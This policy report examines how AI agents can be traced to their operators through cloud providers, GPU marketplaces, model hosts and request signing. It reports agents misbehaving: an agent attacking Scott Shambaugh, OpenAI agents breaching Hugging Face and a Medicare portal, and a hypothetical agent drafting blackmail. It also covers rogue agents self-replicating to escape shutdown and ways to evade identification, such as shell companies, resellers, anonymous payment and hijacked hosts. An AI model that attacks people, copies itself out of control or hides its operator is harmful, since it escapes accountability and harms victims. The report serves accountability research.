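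Disguising training does not help a developer much, because a disguise can only add to the work. A developer can generate fake internet traffic to make training look like inference, but the training still needs the same number of operations. This is the strongest part of the argument, but it does not apply to agents, which can run without using an amount of computing that would be hard to hide. One H100 running at full speed for a year performs about 3 × 10²² operations, 3% of the lower threshold. The method would correctly classify an agent on that chip as not training a model, but it would classify almost everything else in the data centre the same way, so it could not distinguish the agent from other workloads.

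Seferis and Fist ran no experiments. Their case rests on five assumptions about frontier training, most of which fail for agents.

| Assumption | Does it hold for agents? |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten providers can do the work | No. Almost any hosting company can run a harness |
| Providers can measure operations, link speeds and traffic | Yes, but these do not distinguish agents from other programs |
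| Providers identify their customers | Only in some countries and at some providers |
| Providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body | The jobs are too small, unless providers report nearly everybody |
| The customer needs to finish within about 18 months | No. An agent can do harm within minutes |

The third assumption is weaker than Seferis and Fist suggest, even for training. They write that cloud providers are already required to verify identities, but the American programme never got beyond a proposal. The assumption matters because the method adds up work by customer, so a developer who opened accounts in the names of five shell companies would look like five customers unless the providers discovered the common owner.

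They accept false alarms because so few companies can afford frontier training that a regulator could inspect them all. Like Egan and Heim's threshold, this approach works only for large customers.

Seferis and Fist concede that training with almost no communication between its parts would defeat the method. Experiments with small models have cut the communication by a factor of about 500, but they think that even a thousandfold cut would leave enough traffic to detect in frontier training. Agents already work with very little communication. For example, ten agents at ten providers can divide up a job by sharing a to-do list of a few kilobytes.

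### Labelling the traffic

Since a provider cannot reliably find an agent by watching its servers, binding depends on attaching a label to the agent's traffic. The provider can issue a credential to each virtual machine or separately running program. Amazon and Google already let a program on a rented machine fetch a signed document that identifies the machine and the account. If the Lisbon agent presented this document to a website, the site could check the signature and cite the machine and account in a complaint, while the provider would keep the customer's name private.

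Such a credential identifies a machine, so several agents on one server would share it unless the firm separated them. The firm could also withhold it. A website could block visitors who don't present the credential, but that would also block human visitors, whose browsers don't have one.

Another approach is to sign each outgoing request. In a method called Web Bot Auth, the agent's platform creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. It uses the private key to sign details of each request, such as the name of the website and an expiry time. The website, or a company like Cloudflare on its behalf, checks the signature against the published key. An agent that falsely gives another platform's name will fail this check unless it has that platform's private key.

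Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduces a category of "signed agents" for agents that end users direct. The platform that hosts the agent or its remote browser signs the requests, so a website can tell which platform they come from but not which user is responsible. Visa and Mastercard have built schemes on the same method. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that these let merchants recognise shopping agents registered with a payment network, so a merchant has someone to ask about an agent.

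A legal duty on cloud providers could not easily get agents' requests signed, because when a harness encrypts a request, the provider cannot add a signature without decrypting it first. The customer would have to install the signing software or agree to use a relay. Small operators may not get recognition even if they want it. Agent Community, a website about agents, criticises Cloudflare's programme for requiring applicants to reach a minimum volume of traffic and for removing them from the list if they become inactive. A single agent on a virtual machine, like the one that attacked Shambaugh, might well not qualify.

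If an operator declines to sign its requests, websites have to guess its identity from its behaviour. Cloudflare investigated the AI search company Perplexity after customers complained that it was still reading sites that had blocked its declared crawlers. Cloudflare concluded that Perplexity was disguising its crawlers, removed it from the list of verified bots and added rules to block the traffic. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, which rents out remote browsers, for Perplexity's own. Signed requests from BrowserBase would have helped settle the dispute.

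Published address ranges need less cooperation from the customer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft publish lists of their clouds' internet addresses, so a website can recognize a request from, say, Amazon's servers and report its time and address to Amazon, which can then look up the customer. Amazon could identify the source more precisely by giving every server its own address, which is practical with the newer IPv6 system because it has so many addresses. A customer can't opt out of having an address, but can send traffic through a VPN or another relay so that the website receives only the relay's address.

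#### Cloudflare's proposal of November 2026

Thousands of people may use the same consumer agent service, such as Meta's Muse, so a website that blocks the service because of one abusive user shuts out all the others. Cloudflare discusses this problem in its position paper *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that Cloudflare's customers can now use a code called a Hashed User ID to act against one account behind a shared agent.

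Cloudflare generates these codes cryptographically and separately for each web domain. A website can therefore recognize a returning account without learning the user's name, and two websites cannot match their codes to track a user. The code seems to come from the user's account at the website, since Cloudflare introduced it alongside tools against fake sign-ups. If so, the agent's operator relays nothing about the user. An agent that reads pages without logging in would have no code, and a banned user could get a new one by opening another account.

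Passing on information about the user is a longer-term aim. Cloudflare announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, that will propose to standards bodies ways for agents to prove who they are and whom they work for. According to Rijo, the underlying principle is that websites should be able to hold users who visit through an agent as accountable as those who visit directly. The position paper mainly concerns agents that run off the user's device, usually as a service from an operator, which could vouch for its users. The Lisbon firm runs its own harness, so it would be vouching for itself unless its cloud provider also confirmed its identity.

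Cloudflare already lets users identify their agents voluntarily. Fortune (2026) reported in August that any user could get a permanent web address as an identity and assign it to several agents. Users can remain pseudonymous. A merchant might recognise a returning customer by the address, but police would need another record to find the person.

Cloudflare expects websites to become less able to refuse unlabelled agents over time. While most visitors are human, a site can block intermediaries and ask people to visit directly, but it can't do this once agents make up most of its traffic. Being refused by websites is the main penalty for declining a label, so that penalty would weaken unless labelled agents become so common that sites can turn the others away without losing much traffic.

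### The OpenAI incidents of May to July 2026

OpenAI attributed the July break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents five days after Hugging Face disclosed it. An OpenAI agent had also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to the Australian publication Information Age. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. These dates do not show how much of the delay came from finding the responsible agent and how much came from deciding to tell anyone.

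If the agents' traffic had gone through a gateway that signed their requests, Hugging Face could have known where to ask as soon as it examined its logs. An agent that reaches the internet by a route its operator did not plan for would bypass the gateway, and its requests would be unsigned. An operator can reduce that risk by blocking every other route out of the test environment and recording at the gateway which test run opened each connection. When a victim reports an attack, the operator can search those records for the victim's address and find the run.

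## GPU rental marketplaces and small GPU clouds

The cloud providers discussed so far run the machines they rent out, so police who have an internet address can ask one company which customer was using the machine behind it. A GPU rental marketplace matches renters with many separate owners, some of whom keep their machines at home. Information about who used which machine is therefore more scattered, and the owner and renter may never learn each other's names.

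### How a rental goes through

Vast.ai is a marketplace where both large data centres and people with a single workstation rent out machines. An owner installs Linux and Vast.ai's software, opens some network ports on the router, and lists the machine with an hourly price and an end date. A renter searches the listings by chip, memory and price, picks a ready-made software package and clicks to rent. Vast.ai's software then starts a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and programs, on the owner's machine. The renter connects to it over the internet and can run an open-weight model, a harness or both.

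The owner can see that a chip is in use and earning money, but Vast.ai has no established way for owners to message renters. The *Supplier Hosting Agreement* (2024) of TensorDock, another marketplace, forbids owners to look at renters' data without TensorDock's written consent, or to seek customers' contact details to deal with them directly. Runpod bans owners from inspecting renters' data or analysing their usage patterns, and removes those who do. These rules sensibly protect renters whose data is on a stranger's computer, but they also leave the owner unable to tell whose agent was running there.

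Renters know just as little about owners. Vast.ai usually tells them only where a machine is located. When Nanos, Nishball and Patel tested the service for *Vast.ai*, their review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, they had to guess who owned their machine in Czechia from its internet address. Runpod customers made a similar complaint to SemiAnalysis.

If a rented machine is in someone's home, an agent on it normally reaches the internet through the owner's home connection. Police who trace the agent's IP address will find the owner first, and the owner can only refer them to the marketplace. The marketplace knows which accounts rented the machine, but it may not be able to tell which one ran the agent. Vast.ai lets the owner of an eight-GPU machine rent out each GPU separately, so eight customers could share one IP address. It also sells interruptible rentals, in which the highest bidder's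 container runs while the others wait, so the customer using a given GPU can change at any moment. To identify the right account, the marketplace would need exact times and a log of which container opened which connection.

A small GPU cloud is simpler than a marketplace because one company holds the account, the payment record and the rental history. That company owns or leases the chips, signs up customers under its own name and assigns them machines. There are many such companies. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 GPU clouds of all sizes. An identity duty would work much as it does for a large cloud provider, but many more companies would have to carry it out.

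### What the services ask of each side

GPU rental marketplaces check hardware owners more carefully than they check renters. Vast.ai's *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue* includes identity verification in an owner's first step, even for owners with one machine. Its *Guide to Taxes* explains how owners receive payouts and tax forms. Renters only have to verify an email address and deposit $5.

Runpod's *Billing overview* and *Community Cloud host program* describe a similar difference. TensorDock's *Terms of Service (TOS)* (2024) give the company the right to verify a renter's details but don't require it to. The table also includes Genesis Cloud and Vultr, which are not marketplaces. Genesis Cloud is a small GPU cloud, and Panchal's *Payment Method Requirements for Genesis Cloud Services* (2025) sets out its rules. Vultr is a general cloud provider that also rents out GPUs.

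| Service | What renters provide | How renters pay | What machine owners provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | Verified email address, deposit of at least $5 | Card, or cryptocurrency through BitPay or Crypto.com | Identity verification, hosting agreement, payout account |
| Runpod | Account and prepaid balance, from $10 | Card; cryptocurrency, after any required identity check; invoice above $5,000 | Identity verification (closed to new owners) |
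| TensorDock | Accurate details, which the company may verify; age 18 or over | Card or another accepted method, sometimes in advance | Payout account linked to a bank account, or bank details |
| Genesis Cloud | A card that passes the bank's 3D Secure check | Credit card; no prepaid cards by default | Not a marketplace |
| Vultr | A valid payment method | Card, PayPal, Alipay, or cryptocurrency through BitPay | Not a marketplace |

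Other marketplaces are looser or stricter than these. Clore.ai renters sign up with an email address and password, according to its *FAQ*, which lists only cryptocurrencies as payment methods. The *Terms of Service* (2026) of MicroDC, a little-known marketplace, require both renters and owners to upload a government identity document and pass a liveness check, which tests that a real person is in front of the camera. It is unclear whether a large marketplace could require this without losing customers.

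Marketplaces have commercial reasons to check owners more closely than renters. They send money to owners, which brings tax paperwork, and a dishonest owner could steal a customer's data. A renter who has paid in advance is less of a financial risk. But the renter's name is the one that matters for tracing an agent.

Some companies treat payment as the identity check. Vultr's *Why do I need to enter a payment method?* and DigitalOcean's page of the same title both say that a valid payment method verifies the customer's identity. This is reasonable for an ordinary bank card, because the bank has already identified the cardholder and police can ask it for the name. It works less well for a stolen or prepaid card. DigitalOcean refuses prepaid cards, while Runpod accepts them and asks for deposits of at least $100. With cryptocurrency, whether the payment identifies the customer depends on the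 identity checks made by the payment processor or the exchange that sold the coins.

### What an hour costs

Nvidia's H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 120 billion parameters, about the size of OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, takes up about 60 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in four bits. That leaves some room for the text an agent builds up as it works. The largest open-weight models need several GPUs.

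The Vast.ai price below is from gpu-cost.pages.dev's *NVIDIA H100 SXM rental price per hour* (2026). The Runpod, Amazon and Microsoft prices are from Spheron's *H100 price per hour 2026* (2026). The prices for Lambda and Nebius, two specialist GPU clouds, are from IntuitionLabs.

| Service | Price per H100 per hour | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai, marketplace median | $1.93 | June |
| Runpod, Community Cloud | $1.99 to $2.69 | October |
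| Runpod, Secure Cloud | $2.89 to $3.99 | October |
| Lambda, in an eight-GPU server | $3.99 | Autumn |
| Nebius | $4.50 | October |
| Amazon, in an eight-GPU server | About $6.88 | October |
| Microsoft Azure | About $12.29 | July |

At these prices, a spending threshold would be a poor trigger for identity checks. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh was active for 59 hours. Running a model on a dedicated H100 for that long would cost about $114 at Vast.ai's median price and $235 at Runpod's top one. If a rule exempted customers who spent less than $500 a month, someone paying the Vast.ai price could run a model for more than ten days without being checked.

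Runpod's default spending limit of $80 an hour doesn't restrict agents much either. It is enough to rent 20 H100s at $3.99 an hour each, so one account could run 200 agents if each chip served ten, as in the earlier export-rule example.

GPU marketplaces may lose less revenue by introducing identity checks when chips are scarce, because a marketplace that turns away an unidentified renter can probably rent the machine to someone else. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity had sold out.

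### Who would carry the duty

Suppose a two-person firm in Lisbon rents a GPU from a reseller in Dubai. The reseller got it through an American marketplace from a man in Brno, who owns the machine and keeps it at home. The firm's AI agent sends a threat, and police trace it to the man's home connection. The man, the marketplace and the reseller all helped supply the computing, and a law could put the identity duty on any of them.

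The owner is the worst choice to check a renter's identity, because he has never dealt with the Lisbon firm and may not look inside the container. If the law made him check passports, renters would have to send copies to strangers all over the world each time they used a new machine. He could reasonably keep a record of which marketplace was using his machine and when, since police will come to him first.

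The marketplace is a much better enforcement point. It controls the accounts, takes the payments and records which account rented which machine. If it already verifies owners, it could put renters through the same process, and one check per renter would cover every machine on the site. In this chain, however, the marketplace's customer is the reseller in Dubai, so the check would identify only the reseller.

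Only the reseller knows the Lisbon firm. A duty on resellers alone would be hard to enforce, because a reseller needs no hardware, can operate from anywhere and may be tiny. But the marketplace can close the reseller's account, and Commerce's 2024 proposal relied on that leverage.

The best arrangement is probably for each seller to identify its own buyer, and for the marketplace to require resellers to do the same. Police would then go from the man in Brno to the marketplace, then to the reseller, then to the firm. That takes three requests in three countries. If each had a 90% chance of producing a usable record, all three would succeed about 73% of the time.

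A marketplace could instead ban resale. TensorDock makes renters promise that they are buying for themselves and not for resale or use by another entity. The promise gives TensorDock grounds to close a reseller's account, but it does not help the company detect resellers.

The law would also have to define which of these parties is the "provider", and the companies' contracts differ on this. Renters on TensorDock contract with the company itself. On Vast.ai, accepting a listing creates a contract between the renter and the machine's owner. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes Runpod's May 2026 terms, under which Runpod is "only the venue" and not a party to dealings between owners and customers. It also quotes a clause disclaiming Runpod's responsibility for what owners do. A reseller can take the opposite position, as dstack does by contracting with customers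 itself, although an upstream cloud provider supplies the machine.

A duty on "whoever contracts to supply the machine" would therefore fall on TensorDock in one case and on an individual with a computer at home in another. A company could also rewrite its terms to escape the duty. It would be safer to define the provider by function, as the business that opens the renter's account and takes their money.

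### Whether paid access can be closed

Even if the duty is well placed, unidentified users might simply rent elsewhere. People on an online forum argued about this in 2024 while discussing autonomous replication, in which an AI agent outside anyone's control copies itself onto new machines and keeps running. One participant thought it would be hard to stop such agents from making money through crime, but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing, because the more work they did, the easier they would be to find and shut down.

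Others disagreed, arguing that governments could close off paid access only by scrutinizing everyone who bought or rented an ordinary eight-GPU server, and that many places offered chips with hardly any checks. Agents might also use human intermediaries or front companies, or go to countries with weaker rules. One commenter reported renting three servers with eight H100s each the week before, without any identity check.

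The two sides were partly talking about different amounts of computing. The main sceptic did not expect rogue agents to get even 5% of the world's chips and agreed that governments could shut them out of most of the supply, but claimed only that some would remain available. The participants also considered a very large model, with 10 terabytes of weights, spread over 20 servers with eight H100s each. They estimated that an ordinary data-centre connection of one gigabyte per second between the servers would be barely fast enough. At $3.99 an hour each, the 160 chips would cost about $640 an hour, and a marketplace could easily notice a new customer renting that many.

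Marketplace checks could therefore be fairly effective against large unidentified operations. They are much less likely to stop somebody who wants one H100, because that person needs only one marketplace that doesn't check. The sign-up steps at Vast.ai and Clore.ai suggest such marketplaces are still easy to find.

*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, found that AI models could rent cloud servers but struggled to pass identity checks. The institute's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but found no evidence that models attempted to replicate spontaneously.

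The difficulty AI agents had with identity checks in 2025 is weak evidence about today's agents, because models have improved so much since then. A person with a valid passport can also open an account and hand the login to an agent. Even so, the check has some value in that case, because it gives police a person to question.

### When the user is an intruder

Someone who breaks into a customer's machine avoids all of these checks, and security at GPU clouds is often poor enough that this is a practical concern.

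*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports on tests of 32 clusters, or groups of linked servers, from 25 GPU clouds between April and July 2026. (A "neocloud" is a company set up to rent out AI chips.) The testers repeatedly found that one customer could see information about others, and in some cases could read their data. At one provider, several weaknesses together let one customer run programs on another's machines, which the testers demonstrated using two accounts of their own.

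At another provider, the testers used a single access credential to get monitoring data for every customer, including banks, telecoms companies and the intelligence agency of the country where they were testing. The data also covered resellers' customers. A provider may therefore be able to tell apart customers who rent through resellers, even if it doesn't know their names.

The testers relied on weaknesses that were already public, some for more than three years. The providers fixed the problems within the 90 days they were given. These individual cases do not show how common each flaw is, but they probably don't exaggerate the problem, because the providers supplied the clusters knowing that SemiAnalysis would rate them.

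Nanos and colleagues also found that services which separate customers only by containers are much less secure than those which put each container inside a virtual machine. This matters for marketplaces because their customers often rent containers. If a renter broke out of a container on the machine in Brno, an agent could act from the owner's system, outside the container that the marketplace had on record.

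Suppose an intruder runs an agent on a server that a bank has rented from a GPU cloud. The cloud has checked the bank's registration and owners, and its records are correct, but police who trace the agent will get the bank's name. The bank will then have to show from its own logs, if it kept any, that somebody else was using the server.

An intruder may be able to use someone else's agent instead of bringing one. One of the customers the testers found on the badly secured shared system was a prominent company selling access to open-weight models. Nanos and colleagues point out that anybody who took over such a system could change the model's replies before they reached the user. Many people let their harness run commands without approval, so an altered reply could make an honest person's agent attack somebody. The customer record and the agent's identifier would both lead to that person.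 To clear the person's name, an investigator would need to find a difference between the host's log of the replies it sent and the harness's log of the replies it received.

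## Companies that serve open-weight models over an API

Every prompt an agent sends and every reply it receives passes through the inference host's software in readable form. A company that rents out servers or chips normally never reads this text.

### From the harness to the host and back

Suppose the Lisbon firm tells its agent to collect unpaid invoices. The harness runs on the firm's rented server, and the firm pays a host in Amsterdam to run the model. The harness combines the firm's instructions, the task and a description of each tool the model can call, such as tools for reading the ledger and sending email. It adds an API key, a secret string that identifies the firm's account, and sends everything to the host over an encrypted connection. The host decrypts the request, looks up the account and runs the model on the text.

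The model outputs a request to read the ledger. The harness reads it on the firm's own server and sends the whole text, with the ledger entries added, back to the host. A few rounds later, the model outputs a proposed blackmail email to a shop owner. The host then has, at least briefly, the firm's account, the task that led to the threat, its wording and its time.

The host cannot tell whether the email went out. The harness may have asked the firm's owner for approval and been refused. The next request may contain a line saying the email was sent, but a programmer testing the harness with a dummy email tool would produce the same line. The host may not know who the victim is either. The model's reply includes the address if the email tool takes one, but if the tool takes a customer number, only the firm's ledger connects that number to the shop.

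A company that hosts open-weight models sees more of an agent than any other outside company except one that serves its own closed models. A cloud provider has to guess from traffic which of its servers run agents, while a model host receives the list of tools with the request. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses records from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to hundreds of models. OpenRouter records whether each response ends in a tool call, so it can count these responses without reading the prompts. Responses ending in a tool call accounted for 76.8% of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in the first 27 days of September 2026, up from 8.5% a year earlier. This is only a rough measure of agents, because a chatbot that looks up the weather also calls a tool.

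A single request can also reveal a lot about an agent's past. In a sample from summer and autumn 2026, requests for agent tasks averaged 48,282 tokens, or roughly 36,000 English words. Much of that was probably history the harness had already sent in earlier requests.

An account doesn't reliably show which agent is acting, because a firm can use one API key for forty agents. In SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Identity-Aware AI Gateway to track who is using AI* (2026), a security engineer at the freight company Flexport said that shared keys make it "almost impossible to tell who is using an AI service". A host could separate the agents by matching the beginnings of requests, since each call in a job usually repeats the text of the previous one. Many hosts already match requests this way to avoid processing the same text twice. The matching becomes unreliable when an agent's harness shortens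 its history to save money.

### Many sellers of the same model

If the licence allows, anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model. Hosts of the same model compete on price, speed and privacy. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 60 providers on OpenRouter, offering over 300 models between them. No single model consistently accounted for more than about a quarter of open-weight use.

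A closed model has far fewer sellers for an investigator to ask, usually its developer and a few cloud companies.

### Routers and sales without an account

Many customers buy through an intermediary. A router such as OpenRouter gives them one account and one bill, and forwards each request to a host that serves the chosen model. The host's customer is then the router. The table shows how this and other ways of buying change the record.

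| How the Lisbon firm buys its model calls | What the host can see about the buyer | Who can supply a name |
|---|---|---|
| From the host | The firm's account and payment details | The host |
| Through a router | The router's account, sometimes with a code for the firm | The router |
| Through another company's app, which uses a router | The router's account, sometimes with a code for the app or its user | The app's developer, whom the router can identify |
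| By the request, without an account | A payment wallet and an internet address | Possibly the exchange that sold the coins |

OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that a developer can add a string to each request to distinguish its own users. If a host requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends it a scrambled code made partly from that string, never the string itself. If the developer sends no string, all its users share one code.

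The developer chooses the string, which can be a pseudonym. Organisations can register their users' strings with OpenRouter, but this does not create a login, and deactivating a string does not block requests that use it. The string therefore helps the police only if the developer knows which person it refers to.

When a customer uses a router, one company may hold the prompts and responses while another holds the customer's name. OpenRouter stores data about each request, such as the number of tokens, but by default it does not store prompts or responses. It makes exceptions to that default for customers who opt in to logging, for suspected child abuse material, and for certain models where it or the host may keep text to prevent abuse. OpenRouter sorts hosts into those that do not routinely store text, those that may keep it only to prevent abuse, and those that keep it for a stated period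 and may train on it.

If the Lisbon firm chose a host with zero retention, neither the host nor OpenRouter would normally have the text of the threat an hour later. OpenRouter could still show from its activity logs, which customers cannot delete, that the firm's account received a reply a minute before the shop owner received the email. The timing would support other evidence but prove little alone, especially if the firm's agents were making calls all day.

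A router improves the record in one respect, because it can list an agent's calls to different providers' models under one account. If the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had bought all its calls through one router, that router would have had an entry for each of them.

OpenRouter's terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, forbid users to hide their identity, but this rule does not verify anyone's name. According to ConductAtlas' *Cryptocurrency Payment Terms*, customers can also pay with cryptocurrency through Coinbase, and OpenRouter may have no card details to help identify those who do.

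Sellers can also serve customers who have no account. Coinbase introduced x402, a payment protocol for this, in May 2025. The seller's server answers an unpaid request with a price. The buyer's software then signs a payment, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and sends the request again. An agent with a funded wallet can therefore buy access without anyone signing up. The seller still handles the text and could recognise a threat, but it would not know whose agent wrote it. Police might be able to trace the payment to an exchange, because transactions on most blockchains are public.

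Police who trace a stolen API key find the customer it was stolen from rather than the person who used it, just as they do when someone breaks into a rented server. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer keys to access its hosted OpenAI models and had sold that access to others.

### Identity documents

Closed-model companies have begun to ask customers for more than an email address and a payment card. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a check that organisations had to pass to use some of its advanced models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that the check required a government identity document, and that each document could verify only one organisation.

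By August 2026, OpenAI had separate checks for businesses and individuals. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to give its legal name, address, registration number and official documents. An individual has to photograph an original identity document and may also have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for someone to open accounts for many strangers.

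The strictest checks apply to hacking tools. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* reports that, from 1 September 2026, customers in OpenAI's trusted-access programme must log in with a physical security key to use its most advanced cyber models. The key makes it harder for somebody else to use an account after the person who opened it has shown an identity document.

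Anthropic also checks identity selectively. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says that the company is introducing identity and business verification "for a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities and routine integrity checks. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for instance to review an appeal. A privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 also covers document checks for flagged accounts. An Anthropic spokesperson said these would affect only a small subset of users, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

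Running an agent does not by itself trigger any of these checks. An organisation that fails OpenAI's verification can keep the access it already has, so the Lisbon firm might never have to show a passport if an older model is good enough to chase invoices.

Open-weight hosts have generally asked for less proof of identity. In 2025, a developer could join Together AI, DeepInfra or Groq with an email address or an existing Google or GitHub login, and Groq offered a free allowance without a card. Some hosts may have tightened their sign-up since then, but they have a commercial reason not to, because a customer who refuses a check can buy the same model from another host within minutes. OpenAI faces less of this risk because few other companies sell its models.

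OpenAI can require identity documents from customers of its closed models, but it released gpt-oss-120b under a licence that lets any host sell access to it without asking customers who they are.

### How agents divide between closed and open-weight models

How much the hosts' weaker checks matter depends on how many agents use open-weight models. Two kinds of evidence suggest opposite answers, largely because they cover different users.

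*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 agent products as of 31 December 2025. Nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, which are all closed models. Some enterprise products let customers choose between model providers.

The index covers prominent commercial products well. To qualify, a product had to work off the shelf and have substantial public interest, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer on one of several lists of leading AI companies. These rules exclude most agents that people build for themselves, which are the most likely to use a cheap open-weight model. A product with a hundred million users also counts the same in the index as one with ten thousand.

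OpenRouter's usage data shows far more open-weight use. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025. By summer 2026, these models handled most of the tokens for agent tasks. The figures below come from Borri and colleagues, whose data include OpenRouter's classification of about 0.1% of requests between 14 June and 11 October 2026.

| Type of task | Closed: share of tokens | Closed: share of spending | Open-weight: share of tokens | Open-weight: share of spending |
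|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks, such as running a workflow | 24.0% | 74.1% | 72.2% | 25.1% |
| Coding | 26.2% | 70.9% | 70.0% | 28.3% |
| Security audits | 10.0% | 42.2% | 87.3% | 56.8% |
| All requests | 27.1% | 74.4% | 69.4% | 24.5% |

(The shares do not add up to 100% because some models were unclassified.)

Token counts and spending give such different results because closed models cost about nine times as much per token in agent tasks. Neither measure counts agents or their actions. A cheap model that fails several times uses more tokens than an expensive one that succeeds the first time.

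Security audits were the only type of task for which customers spent more on open-weight models than on closed ones. This may be because closed-model companies restrict hacking-related work or require identity checks for it, so some customers go elsewhere. The data don't show why customers chose a model, and security audits made up only 0.9% of the sampled tokens.

The bigger limitation is that OpenRouter carries only about 2% of the world's tokens. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) cautions that OpenRouter's data probably overrepresent developers and sophisticated users. If OpenRouter also carries 2% of the tokens for agent tasks, the open-weight agents on it account for only about 1.4% of agent tokens worldwide. Most people who use a company's own agent product, such as Claude Code or ChatGPT's agent, never go through a router, and neither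 do people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

The evidence suggests that most mainstream agent products run on closed models, and that cost-conscious developers who build their own agents use open-weight models for much of their work. An identity duty that covered only closed-model companies would miss many of these developers' agents.

### An identifier for each session

Chan and colleagues proposed that whoever serves an agent could attach an identifier to it. An inference host could assign one to each session, meaning the series of calls made for one job. When the Lisbon agent's first request arrived, the host would create a random number, store it with the firm's account and return it with every reply. The harness would add the number and the host's name to the agent's emails and web requests. The shop owner would then know which host to contact and could report the number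 to it.

The host cannot add the number to the email, because the harness sends the email. The firm could remove the number or substitute one copied from another agent. The host could prevent copying by signing the number together with the exact text of the proposed email, but then even a harmless change to the email, such as an added comma, would invalidate the signature.

OpenAI already uses part of this design. Its *Safety best practices* asks developers to send a stable "safety identifier" with their requests, so that activity can be traced to an individual end user. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it blocks that user's identifier from its models, according to *Safety checks*. OpenAI can use the identifier to find which of a developer's users is responsible, but the shop owner can't, because the identifier isn't sent to the people the agent contacts. It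 also identifies a user, who may run many agents, rather than a particular agent.

#### Keeping prompts

Customers send hosts source code, contracts and medical questions, and some choose a host because it doesn't store this data. They may fear that session identifiers would lead to stored transcripts. That fear is reasonable, since OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts and responses, according to the company's *Your data*.

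But a host can look up a number without the text, using only the number, the account and the times of the calls, which is little more than OpenRouter already stores. This works if the agent displays its number. If the operator has removed it, the host needs some trace of the content to find the session. It could keep a fingerprint of each proposed email, a short code calculated from the text, and compare it with the fingerprint of the email the shop owner received. That would reveal much less than a transcript, but the fingerprints would not match if the harness had changed a word.

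A number that stayed the same for months would also let websites track an agent's user. A new number for each session would largely prevent this, as would a separate code for each website, like those Cloudflare generates.

#### The cost to small developers

A developer can add a field for a user code to a request in a few minutes. Checking every user's identity costs much more, and a student with a free app cannot pay for thousands of document checks. A sensible rule would require the host to identify the developer and the developer to keep a stable code for each user, with document checks only for riskier uses. However, a check prompted by suspicion may come after the harm, when the person behind the code has already left.

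Small developers also benefit from sending a separate code for each user, because the host can then block an abusive user without blocking the others. OpenRouter warns that if an app sends no user codes, a host's block on one abusive user can affect the app's whole account.

#### Switching to another host

Switching hosts usually only requires changing a web address, a key and perhaps the model's name in the harness's settings. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski found that 70% of OpenRouter accounts used models from at least two providers. If only one host required identity checks and session numbers, customers who disliked this could easily leave, and the host would lose business without making agents much easier to trace.

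A duty on every host in a large market would reduce this problem, particularly if it also applied to routers. A router could refuse to send requests to hosts that did not issue session numbers, much as marketplaces could cut off resellers that did not identify their customers. Hosts abroad could still sell directly to customers, though careless operators would probably not look for them. A determined operator could also download the same model and run it without a host.

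## Peer-to-peer inference networks

The largest open-weight models need several expensive chips, so few people can run one at home. A peer-to-peer inference network pools strangers' machines over the internet to run these models, so police have no single host to ask about the Lisbon firm's agent. But many services advertised as decentralised have a company that takes the requests, and an identity duty could apply to that company.

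### How strangers' machines run one model

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which processes the output of the one before. Several machines can therefore run a model together if each holds a block of consecutive layers. *Petals* (2022) presented an early system of this kind. It ran BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on consumer GPUs at about one step per second, according to *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026).

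Later designs follow similar steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Large Language Model Inference*, propose one in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallax*, describe a system they built. Together, the two give this sequence:

1. A new machine creates a pair of cryptographic keys and contacts a few machines already in the network. It downloads its layers, checks that nobody has altered them and publishes a signed notice of what it can run. In Parallax, performance data goes into a distributed hash table, a directory that the machines store between them.
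2. For each request, the software picks a chain of machines that covers every layer once and in order. Parallax machines publish their speed and the delays between them every second or two, so the software can pick the fastest chain at that moment.
3. The first machine runs the text through its layers and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to the second machine, and so on. The last machine's output gives the next token, which goes back to the start for another trip. Each machine keeps its intermediate results so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again.
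4. If a machine drops out, its directory entries expire and another machine takes over its layers. The replacement may lack the stored results, in which case the network has to process the whole conversation again.
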